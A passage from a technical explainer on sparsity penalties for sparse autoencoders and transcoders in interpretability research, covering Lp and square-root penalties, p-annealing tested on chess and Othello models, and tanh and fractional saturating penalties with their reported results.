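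A ReLU passes no gradient at zero under any penalty, so in practice Lp differs from L1 in how it treats activations just above zero. With p = 1/2, a token on which a latent has an activation of 0.0001 contributes 50 times as much penalty gradient as it would under L1. Gradient descent lowers that activation by changing the encoder weights, which the latent uses on every input. A few tokens on which the latent is barely active can therefore push down its activations on all the others and, in the worst case, kill the latent.

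### Taming the infinite slope

The infinite slope is also a numerical problem, since most latents are at exactly zero on any given input. Multiplying an infinite penalty slope by the ReLU's slope of zero has no defined result, and a program that attempts it can corrupt the whole update. A simple remedy is to add a small constant ε inside the power:

S(f) = Σ (f_i + ε)^p

The slope at zero is then p ε^(p−1). For the square root (p = 1/2), the slope is 50 when ε = 0.0001 and 5 when ε = 0.01.

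The constant ε also lets strong coefficients move away from zero. With λ = 0.4, zero stops being a local minimum once a exceeds 0.1/√ε, which is 10 for ε = 0.0001 but only 1 for ε = 0.01. Strong activations hardly change, because adding 0.01 to an activation of 3 barely changes the penalty's slope. Near zero, however, a larger constant makes the penalty behave more like L1.

Tests of this choice for Lp itself are hard to find, but *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* describes a similar trade-off on GPT-2 small. Its penalty was a smooth approximation of L0 that levels off at high activations and also includes a small constant. Reducing the constant improved the final SAE slightly but required more training tokens.

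The shape of the ReLU encoder is a further obstacle, which a constant does not remove. The ideal solution jumps from 0 to 0.342 at the cut-off, but a ReLU's output rises continuously from zero. If a single latent with a ReLU encoder starts to fire at a = 0.513 and reaches 2.94 at a = 3, its activation at a = 1 is only 0.58, far below the ideal 0.894. Lowering the cut-off would raise this activation but let in more noise. So even with perfect optimisation, a standard SAE can achieve only part of the improvement in the table, and some weak activations will remain.

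### The square-root experiment on Pythia-70M

The main published experiment with a fixed p is in a blog post by Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*. They started from the observation that an SAE's strongest activations usually made sense while the weakest did not. If 20 latents were active on a token, about the top five were reasonably interpretable and the rest were progressively less so. Lucia Quirke had trained SAEs with the square-root penalty and informally noticed fewer of these weak activations.

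The SAEs reconstructed residual stream activations from layer 3 of Pythia-70M-deduped, a language model with 70 million parameters. The residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output. The SAEs trained on 400 million tokens, without resampling or ghost grads. For each penalty, the team varied λ, replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, and plotted the model's prediction loss against L0.

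The square-root penalty gave a lower prediction loss than L1 at the same L0 over most of the range, but became worse at an L0 of around 15. It also reduced the squared reconstruction error. Riggs and Brinkmann plot these gains but do not quantify them. The reversal at low L0 may occur because very sparse codes need a large λ, which deepens the trap near zero.

The most striking improvement was in the length of the reconstructions relative to the original vectors. Less shrinkage would produce this, but so would capturing more of the input. The cosine similarity between reconstructions and originals, which does not depend on length, also improved. For a single vector, γ equals the length ratio divided by the cosine similarity, so measuring γ would have distinguished between the two explanations, but the post does not report it.

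The median activation among active latents was 0.28 with the L1 penalty and 0.43 with the square-root penalty. This increase is also ambiguous, because the median rises both when strong activations shrink less and when weak ones disappear.

Riggs and Brinkmann then tried p = ¼ by taking the square root twice, and it did worse than p = ½. Since p = ¼ looks better in the one-latent table, this result suggests that local minima or the limits of the encoder outweighed the reduction in shrinkage. They also proposed √(0.1f) as a possible refinement, to move the point at which the penalty becomes gentler than L1. But √(0.1f) is about 0.32 × √f, which is equivalent to using a smaller λ. Changing the shape of the penalty requires a different p, a constant added inside the root, or another function.

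The square-root SAEs also had more latents that fired on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens. The sample contained 100,000 tokens, so latents below that threshold never fired in it, and the comparison can't distinguish rare latents from dead ones.

### Removing the weakest activations

The second half of the post's title refers to a separate step after training, which sets the lowest activations to zero. Riggs and Brinkmann compared four rules on one SAE:

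- Remove a fixed number of the weakest activations on each input.
- Remove activations below a percentage of the latent's maximum.
- Remove the lowest percentile of each latent's activations.
- Remove all activations below one global threshold, such as 0.1.

The global threshold worked best. It could halve L0 while raising prediction loss by about 0.08, and SAEs with different values of λ showed a similar pattern. Removing the weak activations worsened both the reconstruction error and the model's predictions. Removing mere noise should have worsened only the reconstruction error, so the weak activations carried some information that the model uses.

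It is hard to say how much this step contributed to the overall gain. Halving L0 does not by itself show an improvement, since raising λ also lowers L0 and increases prediction loss somewhat. The post gives no figures for how much of the combined result came from the threshold and how much from the square root. The two steps also overlap, because both remove weak activations while largely sparing strong ones. However, the threshold gives the encoder the jump that a ReLU lacks. The post originally described the threshold as equivalent to adding a constant to the encoder bias, until a commenter pointed out that changing the bias also lowers strong activations. JumpReLU SAEs build the same kind of threshold into training.

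The results are somewhat less certain because most of the test text began in the middle of a document, where Pythia-70M-deduped predicts poorly, so its loss was about 5.0 instead of 3.5. The team later evaluated the SAEs again on the Pile, the text collection they had trained on, and found similar results except at low L0. The evidence still comes from one layer of one very small model.

### Later tests

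Few researchers have since tested a fixed p on language models. Karvonen and colleagues, who worked with models trained on chess and Othello transcripts, found benefits from p below one in initial experiments but saw training get stuck in local optima. Their published method therefore starts at p = 1 and lowers p during training. *Aligned Training* (2026) tests this annealed version on Pythia-160M, so its results don't show how a fixed p would perform.

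The closest recent comparison, in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025), uses a log-based penalty instead of a power. The two are related because (f^p − 1)/p approaches log f as p approaches zero. The log-based penalty clearly separated active from inactive latents, whereas L1 left no clear boundary between large and very small values. The one-latent solution for p below one has the same kind of gap between active and inactive values, but the paper's result doesn't show how well any particular p reconstructs language-model activations at a given L0.

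A fixed p is still easy to try in SAELens, where it is a single setting for standard SAEs, with 0.7 as the example value in the documentation. But Decode Research now labels the standard architecture as legacy and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU for better performance.

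## p-annealing: lowering p during training

A small fixed p creates a trap at zero that L1 does not have, so Karvonen and colleagues start training with L1 and lower p only later. They call this method p-annealing and adapted it from p-continuation, a technique in compressive sensing, the field concerned with recovering sparse signals from few measurements.

The one-latent problem shows what this can achieve. Take λ = 0.4 and keep it fixed for now. Under L1, true coefficients of 0.3, 0.45 and 1 give activations of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.8. Now lower p slowly to 0.5 and let each activation follow its nearest minimum:

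- The coefficient of 1 ends at an activation of 0.894, the best value for p = 0.5, and never comes near the trap.
- The coefficient of 0.3 loses its minimum above zero before p reaches 0.8, so the latent switches off.
- The coefficient of 0.45 ends at 0.25, with a loss of 0.24. Switching the latent off would give a loss of only 0.20, but gradient descent can't get there without first going uphill.

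Annealing thus protects strong activations from the trap, but it can leave some weak ones active that the best solution would remove.

### The schedule

Karvonen and colleagues trained each SAE on 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, which comes to about 36,600 steps. The schedule works as follows:

1. For the first 10,000 steps, p stays at 1, so this phase is ordinary L1 training with unit-norm decoder vectors.
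2. From then on, p falls linearly and reaches 0.2 at the end of training. It drops by about 0.03 every 1,000 steps and passes 0.5 after about 26,600 steps.
3. Each time p changes, the algorithm rescales λ so that the penalty keeps the same size.

The endpoint has to stay above zero because the penalty's slope, p f^(p−1), contains p as a factor and vanishes at p = 0.

The team published its training code in a library called dictionary_learning. A copy accompanies *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025). The copy's default settings differ from those in the team's paper, so anyone reproducing the paper has to change them. By default, annealing starts at step 15,000 with a target of p = 0, and the penalty takes the p-th root of the sum, which the paper's version omits. The code also lowers p in a few large steps instead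 of continuously. It uses ten values of p but never reaches the last one, so with an endpoint of 0.2, the lowest p used would be about 0.29.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, lowers p linearly from 2 to 0.4 over the whole run, on the grounds that optimisation is much easier at p = 2. This keeps p above 1 for the first 62.5% of training. During that time the penalty's slope goes to zero as a value approaches zero, so the penalty shrinks large values but hardly pushes small ones to exactly zero, and most of the pressure towards true sparsity comes later in the run.

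### Rescaling λ

Lowering p changes the size of the penalty as well as its shape. As p falls from 1 to 0.2, the unweighted penalty on an activation of 0.1 rises from 0.1 to 0.63, while the penalty on an activation of 4 falls from 4 to 1.32. Whether the total penalty rises or falls depends on whether most activations are below or above 1.

Karvonen and colleagues found that a constant λ made the penalty far too weak at the start of training, when p was large, and gave worse results than keeping p constant. This would be expected if most activations were below 1, because the penalty then grows as p falls, and a λ that gives the right sparsity at p = 0.2 is too small at p = 1. The L1 phase therefore produces a dense code, which is a poor starting point for the difficult low-p phase.

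To avoid this, the algorithm keeps a queue of latent activations from the most recent batches. When p changes from p_old to p_new, it computes the penalty on these activations with both values and sets

λ_new = λ_old × (Σ f^p_old) / (Σ f^p_new)

where the sums run over all latents and all inputs in the queue. Suppose the queue contains just three active latents, with activations of 0.1, 1 and 4, and p goes from 1 to 0.5 in one step. The old sum is 5.1. The new sum is 0.316 + 1 + 2 = 3.316, so the update multiplies λ by 5.1/3.316, or about 1.54. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the sums are 0.8 and 1.47, and λ falls to about 54% of its old value. The published code averages over ten batches by default, which keeps one unusual batch from shifting λ much.

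Rescaling λ also makes the schedule independent of the scale of the activations. If all activation vectors were twice as long, doubling the initial λ would be enough, because the updates would then adjust λ correctly for every later p. No single adjustment would work for a constant λ, because the correct factor is 2 at p = 1 but about 3.5 at p = 0.2.

The update keeps the total penalty the same at the moment when p changes, but L0 can still move as the SAE adapts. The push on individual latents also changes. In the example with activations of 0.1, 1 and 4, L1 with λ = 1 pushes each latent towards zero with a slope of 1. After the change to p = 0.5 and λ = 1.54, the slope rises to 2.43 for the weakest activation and falls to 0.77 and 0.38 for the other two.

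### Why the same penalty causes less shrinkage

The effect on shrinkage follows from a short calculation that holds for a whole SAE, not just for one latent. Multiply all encoder weights and biases by a factor s. Because of the ReLU, every activation is then s times as large, and the penalty is s^p times as large. If training has converged, a small change in s can't improve the loss, so the derivative at s = 1 must be zero. With squared error, and leaving out the decoder bias, this gives

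1 − γ = (p/2) × P / E[x̂ · x]

Here γ is the relative reconstruction bias and P is the average penalty, λ Σ f^p. For a given P, the bias is proportional to p, so annealing from p = 1 to p = 0.2 while rescaling λ should remove roughly four fifths of the shrinkage. This estimate is approximate because P can drift between updates and E[x̂ · x] rises slightly as the reconstruction improves.

In the one-latent problem with a true coefficient of 1, λ starts at 0.4. As p falls from 1 to 0.2, the updates reduce λ to about 0.36 and the activation rises from 0.8 to about 0.96. The shortfall shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.04, which matches the formula.

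### Testing SAEs against a known board

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on two small language models, one trained on transcripts of 16 million chess games between people and the other on transcripts of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Both models have eight layers and activation vectors of 512 dimensions. Their training data included no images or descriptions of the board, but earlier work had shown that one can read the position of the pieces from their activations. This gives researchers a long list of facts that a good SAE should probably recover, which they lack for ordinary text.

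A board state property is a yes-or-no statement about the current position, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of them, one for each of the twelve kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128, one for each colour of disc on each square. Chess also has a set of strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned or the player can still castle.

Two new metrics measure an SAE against these properties. In both, a latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum, and the fractions tested range from 0 to 0.9.

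**Coverage** measures whether single latents correspond to single properties. It is the average, over all properties, of the highest F1 score that any one latent achieves in predicting the property. F1 combines precision (how often the property holds when the latent is on) with recall (how often the latent is on when the property holds). For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72.

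Board reconstruction measures how much of the board position can be recovered from all the latents together. The first step is to find, on 1,000 games, every latent that predicts some property with at least 95% precision. The second step is to predict, on another 1,000 games, that a property holds whenever at least one of its latents is on. The score is the F1 of the predicted board.

The two metrics score combinations differently. A latent that fires only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 is precise for both facts, so it helps with board reconstruction. But it misses every board that has the pawn without the knight, so its recall is low and it adds little to coverage.

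The choice of cut-off matters because weak activations are often less specific. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post by the paper's first author, gives an example. When one latent was active at all, there was a white knight on f3 in 98% of cases and a black bishop on g4 in 79%. When the latent was above half its maximum, the figure for the bishop rose to 98%. The best cut-off for a whole SAE was usually between 0 and 20% of the maximum.

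The team trained more than 500 SAEs per game on the residual stream after the sixth layer, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents (8 or 16 times the activation dimension) and initial values of λ from 0.02 to 2. The table gives the best scores any of them reached on piece positions. For comparison, it also includes scores for SAEs trained on a model with random weights and for linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct answers.

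| Game and metric | SAE, random model | SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, board reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, board reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs recover something the trained models have learned, since scores for the random model are low. But they also miss some of it, especially when latents are taken individually, since they score below the linear probes.

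### Results for p-annealing

The experiment compared standard and Gated SAEs, each trained with L1 and with p-annealing. Among the standard SAEs, p-annealing consistently beat constant L1 in loss recovered at a given L0 and in coverage.

The comparison with Gated SAEs is closer. Standard SAEs with p-annealing reached about the same coverage as Gated SAEs with L1, but the Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered in some of the chess runs. Karvonen and colleagues write that p-annealing looks similar to the Gated SAE on the usual metrics and is clearly better on the new ones, and the blog post also reports the best typical coverage for p-annealed SAEs. The paper shows these results as scatterplots of individual SAEs, without averages or error bars for each method, so it is safer to conclude that p-annealing performs about as well as Gated SAEs. A Gated SAE needs about 50% more compute per forward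 pass than a standard SAE, while an annealed SAE needs no more.

The gains in coverage are more likely to come from the stronger push toward zero on weak activations, which removes cases where a latent fires slightly without its property being present. Reduced shrinkage probably isn't the cause, because coverage and board reconstruction compare each activation with the latent's own maximum, so multiplying all of a latent's activations by the same number changes neither metric. An SAE's score improves only if its latents activate on a better selection of boards.

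None of the four methods uses a fixed p below one, so the results show that annealing p to 0.2 beats L1 but don't separate the benefit of a small p from the benefit of reaching it gradually. The evidence for lowering p gradually comes from the team's initial experiments, in which training with a low p got stuck in local optima. The paper also reports only one starting step and one endpoint for the annealing.

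### Shrinkage in the two games

The appendix compares the relative reconstruction bias γ of the four methods. Karvonen and colleagues report that p-annealing improved γ about as much as the Gated architecture did, and that both did better than the standard SAE with L1. This agrees with the calculation above, at least in direction.

The paper's γ values are harder to use because they describe the two games, not the training methods, so they don't show how p-annealing compares with L1. The paper reports a narrow range of bias with γ ≈ 0.98 for the chess SAEs, and γ ≈ 0.80 for the Othello SAEs. Correcting a γ of 0.80 would require making all reconstructions 25% larger, compared with only 2% for a γ of 0.98. If 0.98 is typical of the chess SAEs, shrinkage was a minor problem there from the start, and p-annealing had little to fix.

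Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference between the games may come from the models or the data. They also found γ unstable for SAEs with an L0 near zero. The numerator and denominator of γ are both close to zero there, so the ratio means little and those points are best ignored. By the formula above, an Othello SAE with γ = 0.80 under L1 should reach roughly 0.96 with p-annealing, but checking this would require separate figures for each method.

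### Combining p-annealing with Gated SAEs

Because p-annealing changes only the sparsity penalty, it also works with other architectures that have one. For Gated SAEs, Karvonen and colleagues replace the L1 term on the gate with λ Σ g^p, where g is the gate's output after a ReLU, and use the same schedule and rescaling. They leave the reconstruction error unchanged, as well as the auxiliary error, which measures reconstruction from the gate's output alone.

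p-annealing can't help a gated SAE in the same way as a standard SAE, because a separate part of the gated network already estimates how strong each activation is. But the L1 penalty still shrinks the gate's output, which conflicts with minimizing the auxiliary error. Lowering p removes most of this pressure from large gate values and increases it on barely positive ones, where it is less clear whether a feature is active.

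According to the blog post, the Gated SAE with p-annealing improved on the standard L1 SAE about as much as either change did alone, measured by L0 and loss recovered. There is therefore little sign that combining the two changes gives a larger gain. The best λ also differed between the Gated SAEs with and without annealing, so each needs its own search over λ.

### From board games to language models

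Board games make evaluation more objective, but researchers still choose the properties to test, and a model may not represent a position the way people do. Even linear probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 kinds of chess property, including pins (0.67) and forks (0.68). A low SAE score on these properties may mean only that the model doesn't represent them as directions. For the same reason, nobody knows what coverage a perfect SAE would have.

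Other properties are too easy to reconstruct. An SAE trained on the random chess model scored 0.95 on reconstructing whether the player still has a queen, against 0.97 for the trained model, because surface features of the transcript are enough to guess the answer. The team excluded the worst cases, pieces on their starting squares, because the length of the game so far predicts them well. Including them would have raised the board reconstruction score of an SAE on the first layer, which contains very little information about the board, from 0.01 to 0.52.

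A larger uncertainty is that a ranking of training methods may not carry over to language models, as the blog post warns. Language models represent far more concepts, and these vary much more in how often they occur. The comparison also covers only one layer of each game model, and only the point in the transcript just before White's move.

*Aligned Training* reports a test on layer 8 of the language model Pythia-160M, using SAEs with 4,096 latents, three random seeds and a short training run of 50 million tokens. With p-annealing alone, about 27% of latents never fired. The paper reports about 20% dead latents for standard L1 SAEs of this size, so annealing did not solve the problem and may have made it slightly worse.

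The paper's own method, aligned training, constrains each latent's encoder weights w and decoder vector d so that

w · d = 1

The constraint sets the dot product of each latent's encoder vector w and decoder vector d to 1, so if the input is a times d, the encoder returns exactly a before the bias is added. Without the constraint, many latents end up with a dot product near zero, so they hardly respond to the direction they are supposed to represent. Training enforces the constraint by adding a suitable multiple of d to a freely learned vector and using the result as w. This needs no extra loss term or new hyperparameter.

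Combining the constraint with p-annealing left almost no dead latents at any sparsity level tested. The combination also explained more of the variance in the activations than p-annealing alone at most sparsity levels, while p-annealing alone was slightly better on loss recovered only for the sparsest SAEs. Aligned training also brings dead latents close to zero with an ordinary L1 penalty, so that reduction is due to the constraint. The experiment does not show what p-annealing adds to an SAE that is already aligned. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence on language models, covering seven training methods that include p-annealing.

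## Tanh and other saturating penalties

Even at the end of p-annealing, with p = 0.2, a stronger activation costs more than a weaker one. A saturating penalty has a ceiling, so beyond a certain strength extra activation is practically free. The best-known example in SAE research uses the hyperbolic tangent, a function that rises from 0 with a slope of one and levels off at 1:

S(f) = (A/B) tanh(Bf)

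The slope of this penalty is

A (1 − tanh²(Bf))

The penalty's slope at zero is A, the same as for L1 with coefficient A. It falls to 42% of A at f = 1/B, 7% at 2/B and 1% at 3/B.

### One latent under a tanh penalty

Since A already sets the strength of the penalty, λ can be 1 in the one-latent problem. The loss is then (a − f)² + (A/B) tanh(Bf), and at a minimum above zero the shortfall is

a − f = (A/2) (1 − tanh²(Bf))

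With A = 0.4 and B = 4, the best activation is zero for every true coefficient below 0.2, as under L1 with λ = 0.4. But a true coefficient of 1 gives an activation of 0.9997, compared with 0.8 under L1. The table compares four penalties, each with its strength set to give a cut-off of 0.2.

| Penalty | a = 0.3 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| Square root (p = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.975 | 2.986 |
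| tanh (A = 0.4, B = 4) | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.9997 | 3.000 |
| L0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1 | 3 |

The tanh penalty removes nearly all the shrinkage from strong activations, while the square-root penalty always leaves a little. Just above the cut-off, the tanh penalty shrinks activations more than the square-root penalty does, and it reduces a coefficient of 0.3 by more than 40%.

A controls how strongly the penalty shrinks a barely active latent, and so sets the cut-off at A/2. B controls how quickly this effect weakens as the activation grows. The maximum penalty for a single latent on one input is A/B. As B approaches zero with A fixed, the penalty approaches L1 with coefficient A. As B increases with A/B fixed, it approaches L0, with a penalty of A/B for every active latent.

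The cut-off is A/2 only while the product AB stays below about 2.6, as in the example above, where AB is 1.6. In that range the one-latent loss is convex, so gradient descent finds its lowest point from anywhere. Beyond it, the loss can have two minima, as with the Lp penalties. With A = 1.6 and B = 4, the ceiling is 0.4, and the best activation jumps from zero to about 0.60 when a passes 0.63, very close to the behavior of L0 at λ = 0.4. But a latent that starts at zero stays there until a reaches 0.8, and one that starts out active can stay active down to a = 0.52. The tanh has a finite slope at zero, so zero stops being a local minimum once a reaches 0.8, whereas under a pure Lp penalty it remains one for every coefficient.

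A ReLU encoder can't reproduce the ideal solution either. If it starts to fire at a = 0.2 and gives the correct value at a = 3, it returns only 0.86 at a = 1, because its output is linear above the threshold. The tanh solution is close to either zero or a almost everywhere, which matches the shape of a JumpReLU.

### A better frontier with worse latents

Anthropic tried the tanh penalty in February 2024, taking the function from Hurley and Rickard's work on measures of sparsity. The team believed that shrinkage partly explained why its SAEs recovered less of the language model's performance than it had hoped. The tanh penalty was meant to keep L1's downward pressure on latents at the edge of activating but remove it from strongly active ones.

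SAEs trained with the tanh penalty recovered more of the model's performance at a given L0 than L1 SAEs did, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to dense latents. The tanh SAEs had many more of them, and the densest fired on over 10% of inputs, considerably more often than the densest latents in the L1 SAEs. Varying A and B over a wide range did not help, nor did several small changes to the architecture.

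One possible explanation was that L1 helps by penalizing strong activations. With λ = 0.4, a latent that fires with an activation of 3 receives a penalty of 1.2 each time under L1, but only 0.1 under the tanh penalty in the example above. Switching from L1 to tanh therefore greatly reduces the penalty on a strong, frequent latent relative to a weak one. In the simplest version of this explanation, only the total downward gradient a latent accumulates over training matters, so a large enough tanh penalty should remove the dense latents. The team rejected that version because the dense latents remained when it increased the penalty.

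The test does not rule out a theory in which it matters where on the curve the gradient falls. At f = 1 and B = 4, the tanh penalty has 0.13% of its initial slope, so A would have to be about 750 times the L1 coefficient to match the L1 penalty's gradient there. At a much smaller A, the penalty would already have switched off most of the weaker latents. Anthropic said that it had no solid theoretical understanding of the effect and set the tanh penalty aside. It was more hopeful about a proposal by Wright and Sharkey to train with a sparsity penalty and then fine-tune some of the SAE's parameters without one.

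The February note is a few paragraphs long and gives no frontier, interpretability scores, or values of A and B. Readers therefore can't tell how much worse the latents were, or whether they were still worse when the SAEs being compared had equal L0.

In June 2024 Anthropic returned to the question indirectly when it tested Gated and TopK SAEs, which have little in common with a tanh penalty except that they also reduce shrinkage. Both reconstructed better than L1 SAEs at the same L0, and both had more dense latents. The team scored 100 latents by hand without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference in consistency between the SAEs. Among the densest latents of a TopK SAE with k = 100, dozens fired on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable, but the team was satisfied with the densest latents of one with k = 20 and 256,000 latents.

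The team concluded that reducing shrinkage commonly produces dense latents, which are harmful at high L0 but seem harmless at low L0. Better reconstruction also allows a lower L0. The tanh result might therefore have been less pathological than the team had thought, at least for SAEs with many latents and few of them active. The team inferred this from other methods and did not train new tanh SAEs for the comparison. Another item in the same update still cited the abandoned tanh experiments as a warning that L0 and loss recovered are only proxies for interpretability.

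### The January 2025 recipe

Seven months later, the tanh penalty was part of Anthropic's published training recipe for SAEs and crosscoders. Its sparsity term is

λ Σ tanh(c f_i ‖d_i‖)

where f_i is the activation of latent i and d_i its decoder vector. In the notation of the one-latent problem, B is c and A is λc, so raising λ raises the initial slope and the ceiling together. The decoder norm inside the tanh closes the rescaling loophole, as it does for L1.

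The recipe sets c to 4. It gives values of λ around 10 and also gives 20 as a reasonable default. λ rises linearly from zero over all of training, whereas in the April 2024 recipe it reached its full value after 5% of training. The latents use the JumpReLU activation function, with thresholds that start at about 1.1 (their logarithms are learned, starting at 0.1). The straight-through gradient reaches all of the SAE's parameters instead of only the thresholds. A separate small loss on latents that don't fire helps keep them alive.

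These constants put the penalty very close to L0. The inputs again have an average length of √n, which is 64 for a model with 4,096 dimensions. If 100 orthogonal latents shared that length equally, each would contribute 6.4 to the reconstruction. With c = 4, the tanh is already within 0.1% of its ceiling at a contribution of 1, so the penalty is about λ for any active latent of ordinary strength, regardless of how active it is. With λ = 20, a latent in the one-latent problem is worth keeping only if it would contribute more than √20, or about 4.5.

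By this calculation, a latent that would contribute 2 should be off, but if it is on, the slope of the penalty there is below 0.0001, so almost nothing on that input pushes it down. The pressure to turn it off presumably comes mostly from inputs on which its pre-activation is close to its threshold. There the straight-through gradient can raise the threshold, which applies to every input. The slow rise of λ may also help. The break-even contribution grows roughly with the square root of λ, so it reaches half its final value after a quarter of training and then rises more slowly, which gives the SAE time to adjust to each new level.

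It is not known how much the tanh contributes to the recipe's performance. Anthropic wrote that it had not extensively ablated its choices, and it published no frontier, interpretability scores or counts of dense latents for them. Compared with February 2024, the recipe changed the activation function, the weighting by decoder norm and the schedule for λ all at once. The learned thresholds supply the jump that a ReLU lacks, and they are perhaps the most plausible reason why a penalty that had failed on its own became usable, but no published experiment isolates their effect.

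### Cross-layer transcoders

Two months after the recipe, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) applied the same penalty to cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of an MLP block (one of the two main components of a transformer layer) from the block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so it has a separate decoder vector for each of those layers. The latents serve as steps in tracing how a model computes an answer. The largest versions had 10 million latents for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

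Their penalty is λ Σ tanh(c f_i ‖d_i‖), where d_i is all of latent i's decoder vectors concatenated. Combining JumpReLU with tanh gave modestly lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than the alternatives the team tried. The paper doesn't name those alternatives or give the margin, and it adds that other activation functions and penalties could probably do about as well. This is a much weaker claim than the one in February 2024, which reported a wide margin. The difference would make sense if the earlier comparison was with plain L1 and the later one with other methods that avoid shrinkage.

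With λ held constant, L0 rose with the number of latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku, so Ameisen and colleagues increased the penalty for the larger transcoders. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds, a range they chose after seeing which settings gave interpretable results in their graphs.

When a latent has decoder vectors for many layers, the tanh penalty barely discourages it from writing to more of them once it is active. Suppose a latent has an activation of 1 and writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer. With c = 4, its penalty is 0.999λ. If it writes a vector of length 1 to each of ten layers, the length of the stacked vector rises to 3.16, but the penalty rises only to 1.000λ. An L1 penalty on the stacked norm would increase by a factor of 3.16.

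This is partly intended, since one latent can then stand for a concept that persists through many layers. But it also encourages shortcuts. Suppose the language model detects a concept in layer 3 and uses it in layer 7 to derive a conclusion. A faithful transcoder needs a latent for each step and incurs a penalty of 2λ. If the conclusion follows reliably from the concept in the training data, one latent in layer 3 can write both outputs with a penalty of only λ, and the intermediate step disappears from the circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this failure in a toy model that computes Boolean functions, where the true circuit is known. The cross-layer transcoder rewrote a deep circuit with several steps as a sum of shallow one-step circuits, and widely used sparsity penalties encouraged the rewrite. There is preliminary evidence from real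 language models, where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders sometimes imply sharply different explanations of the same behaviour. Like the tanh penalty, an L0 count and L1 on the stacked norm favour one latent over two, as in the crosscoder example.

Researchers outside Anthropic have since adopted the recipe. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), a study of vision transformers, gives the same tanh term in its supplement, with the stacked decoder norm and, again, JumpReLU latents. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, follows Anthropic's advice on initialisation and training. Its example transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours to train on eight H100 processors. L0 fell below 100 after a third of the run and kept falling, so intermediate checkpoints are a poor guide to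 the sparsity of the finished transcoder.

One of the main objections to penalties of this kind is that the final L0 is not predictable from the coefficient. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, point out that reaching a target L0 therefore requires repeated training runs, which take a lot of compute for large transcoders. They propose fixing the total number of active latents for each token and letting the transcoder distribute them across layers. On Qwen3-8B-Base, this left 27.1% of the variance unexplained with 360 active latents, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU transcoder with 452. But the JumpReLU transcoder used a penalty based on the distance from a target L0 instead of the tanh penalty, so the comparison does not test the tanh penalty.

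### A fraction in place of tanh

Many other functions rise from zero and level off. They differ mainly in where their slope is large, which determines which activations the penalty pushes strongly toward zero.

| Penalty | Slope just above zero | Slope at f = 1 | Slope at f = 3 | Slope at f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(4f) | 4 | 0.005 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| f / (f + 0.2) | 5 | 0.14 | 0.020 | 0.002 |
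| Sigmoid from 0 to 10 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| log(1 + f²) | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

The penalty f/(f + ε) comes from a series of tests in Farrell's *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*. It reaches half its ceiling at f = ε, then approaches the ceiling slowly. In the one-latent problem, with ε = 0.2 and the strength set for a cut-off of 0.2, it shrinks a coefficient of 1 to 0.994. This is slightly more shrinkage than under the tanh, and the penalty still pushes moderately strong latents down somewhat. The function also loses convexity sooner, and at the cut-off the best activation already jumps from zero to 0.1.

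Farrell trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 1 and compared them with a public SAE that Joseph Bloom had trained with L1. He used the same number of latents, learning rate, batch size and number of training steps as Bloom. The decoder vectors had unit norm. His loss also penalized any latent that fired on fewer than one in 100,000 tokens, and the penalty grew as the latent fired less often. The table gives the results for increasing values of the sparsity coefficient.

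| SAE | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| λ = 0.00003 | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| λ = 0.000035 | 16.94 | 0.00074 | 86 |
| λ = 0.00005 | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| λ = 0.00007 | 10.95 | 0.00087 | 161 |
| λ = 0.00009 | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

The three sparsest SAEs had lower L0, lower error and fewer dead latents than the reference. At λ = 0.00005, the error was about 30% lower with slightly fewer active latents. Farrell found similar improvements at layers 2 and 9. The new SAEs were still improving after 300 million tokens, when the reference had levelled off.

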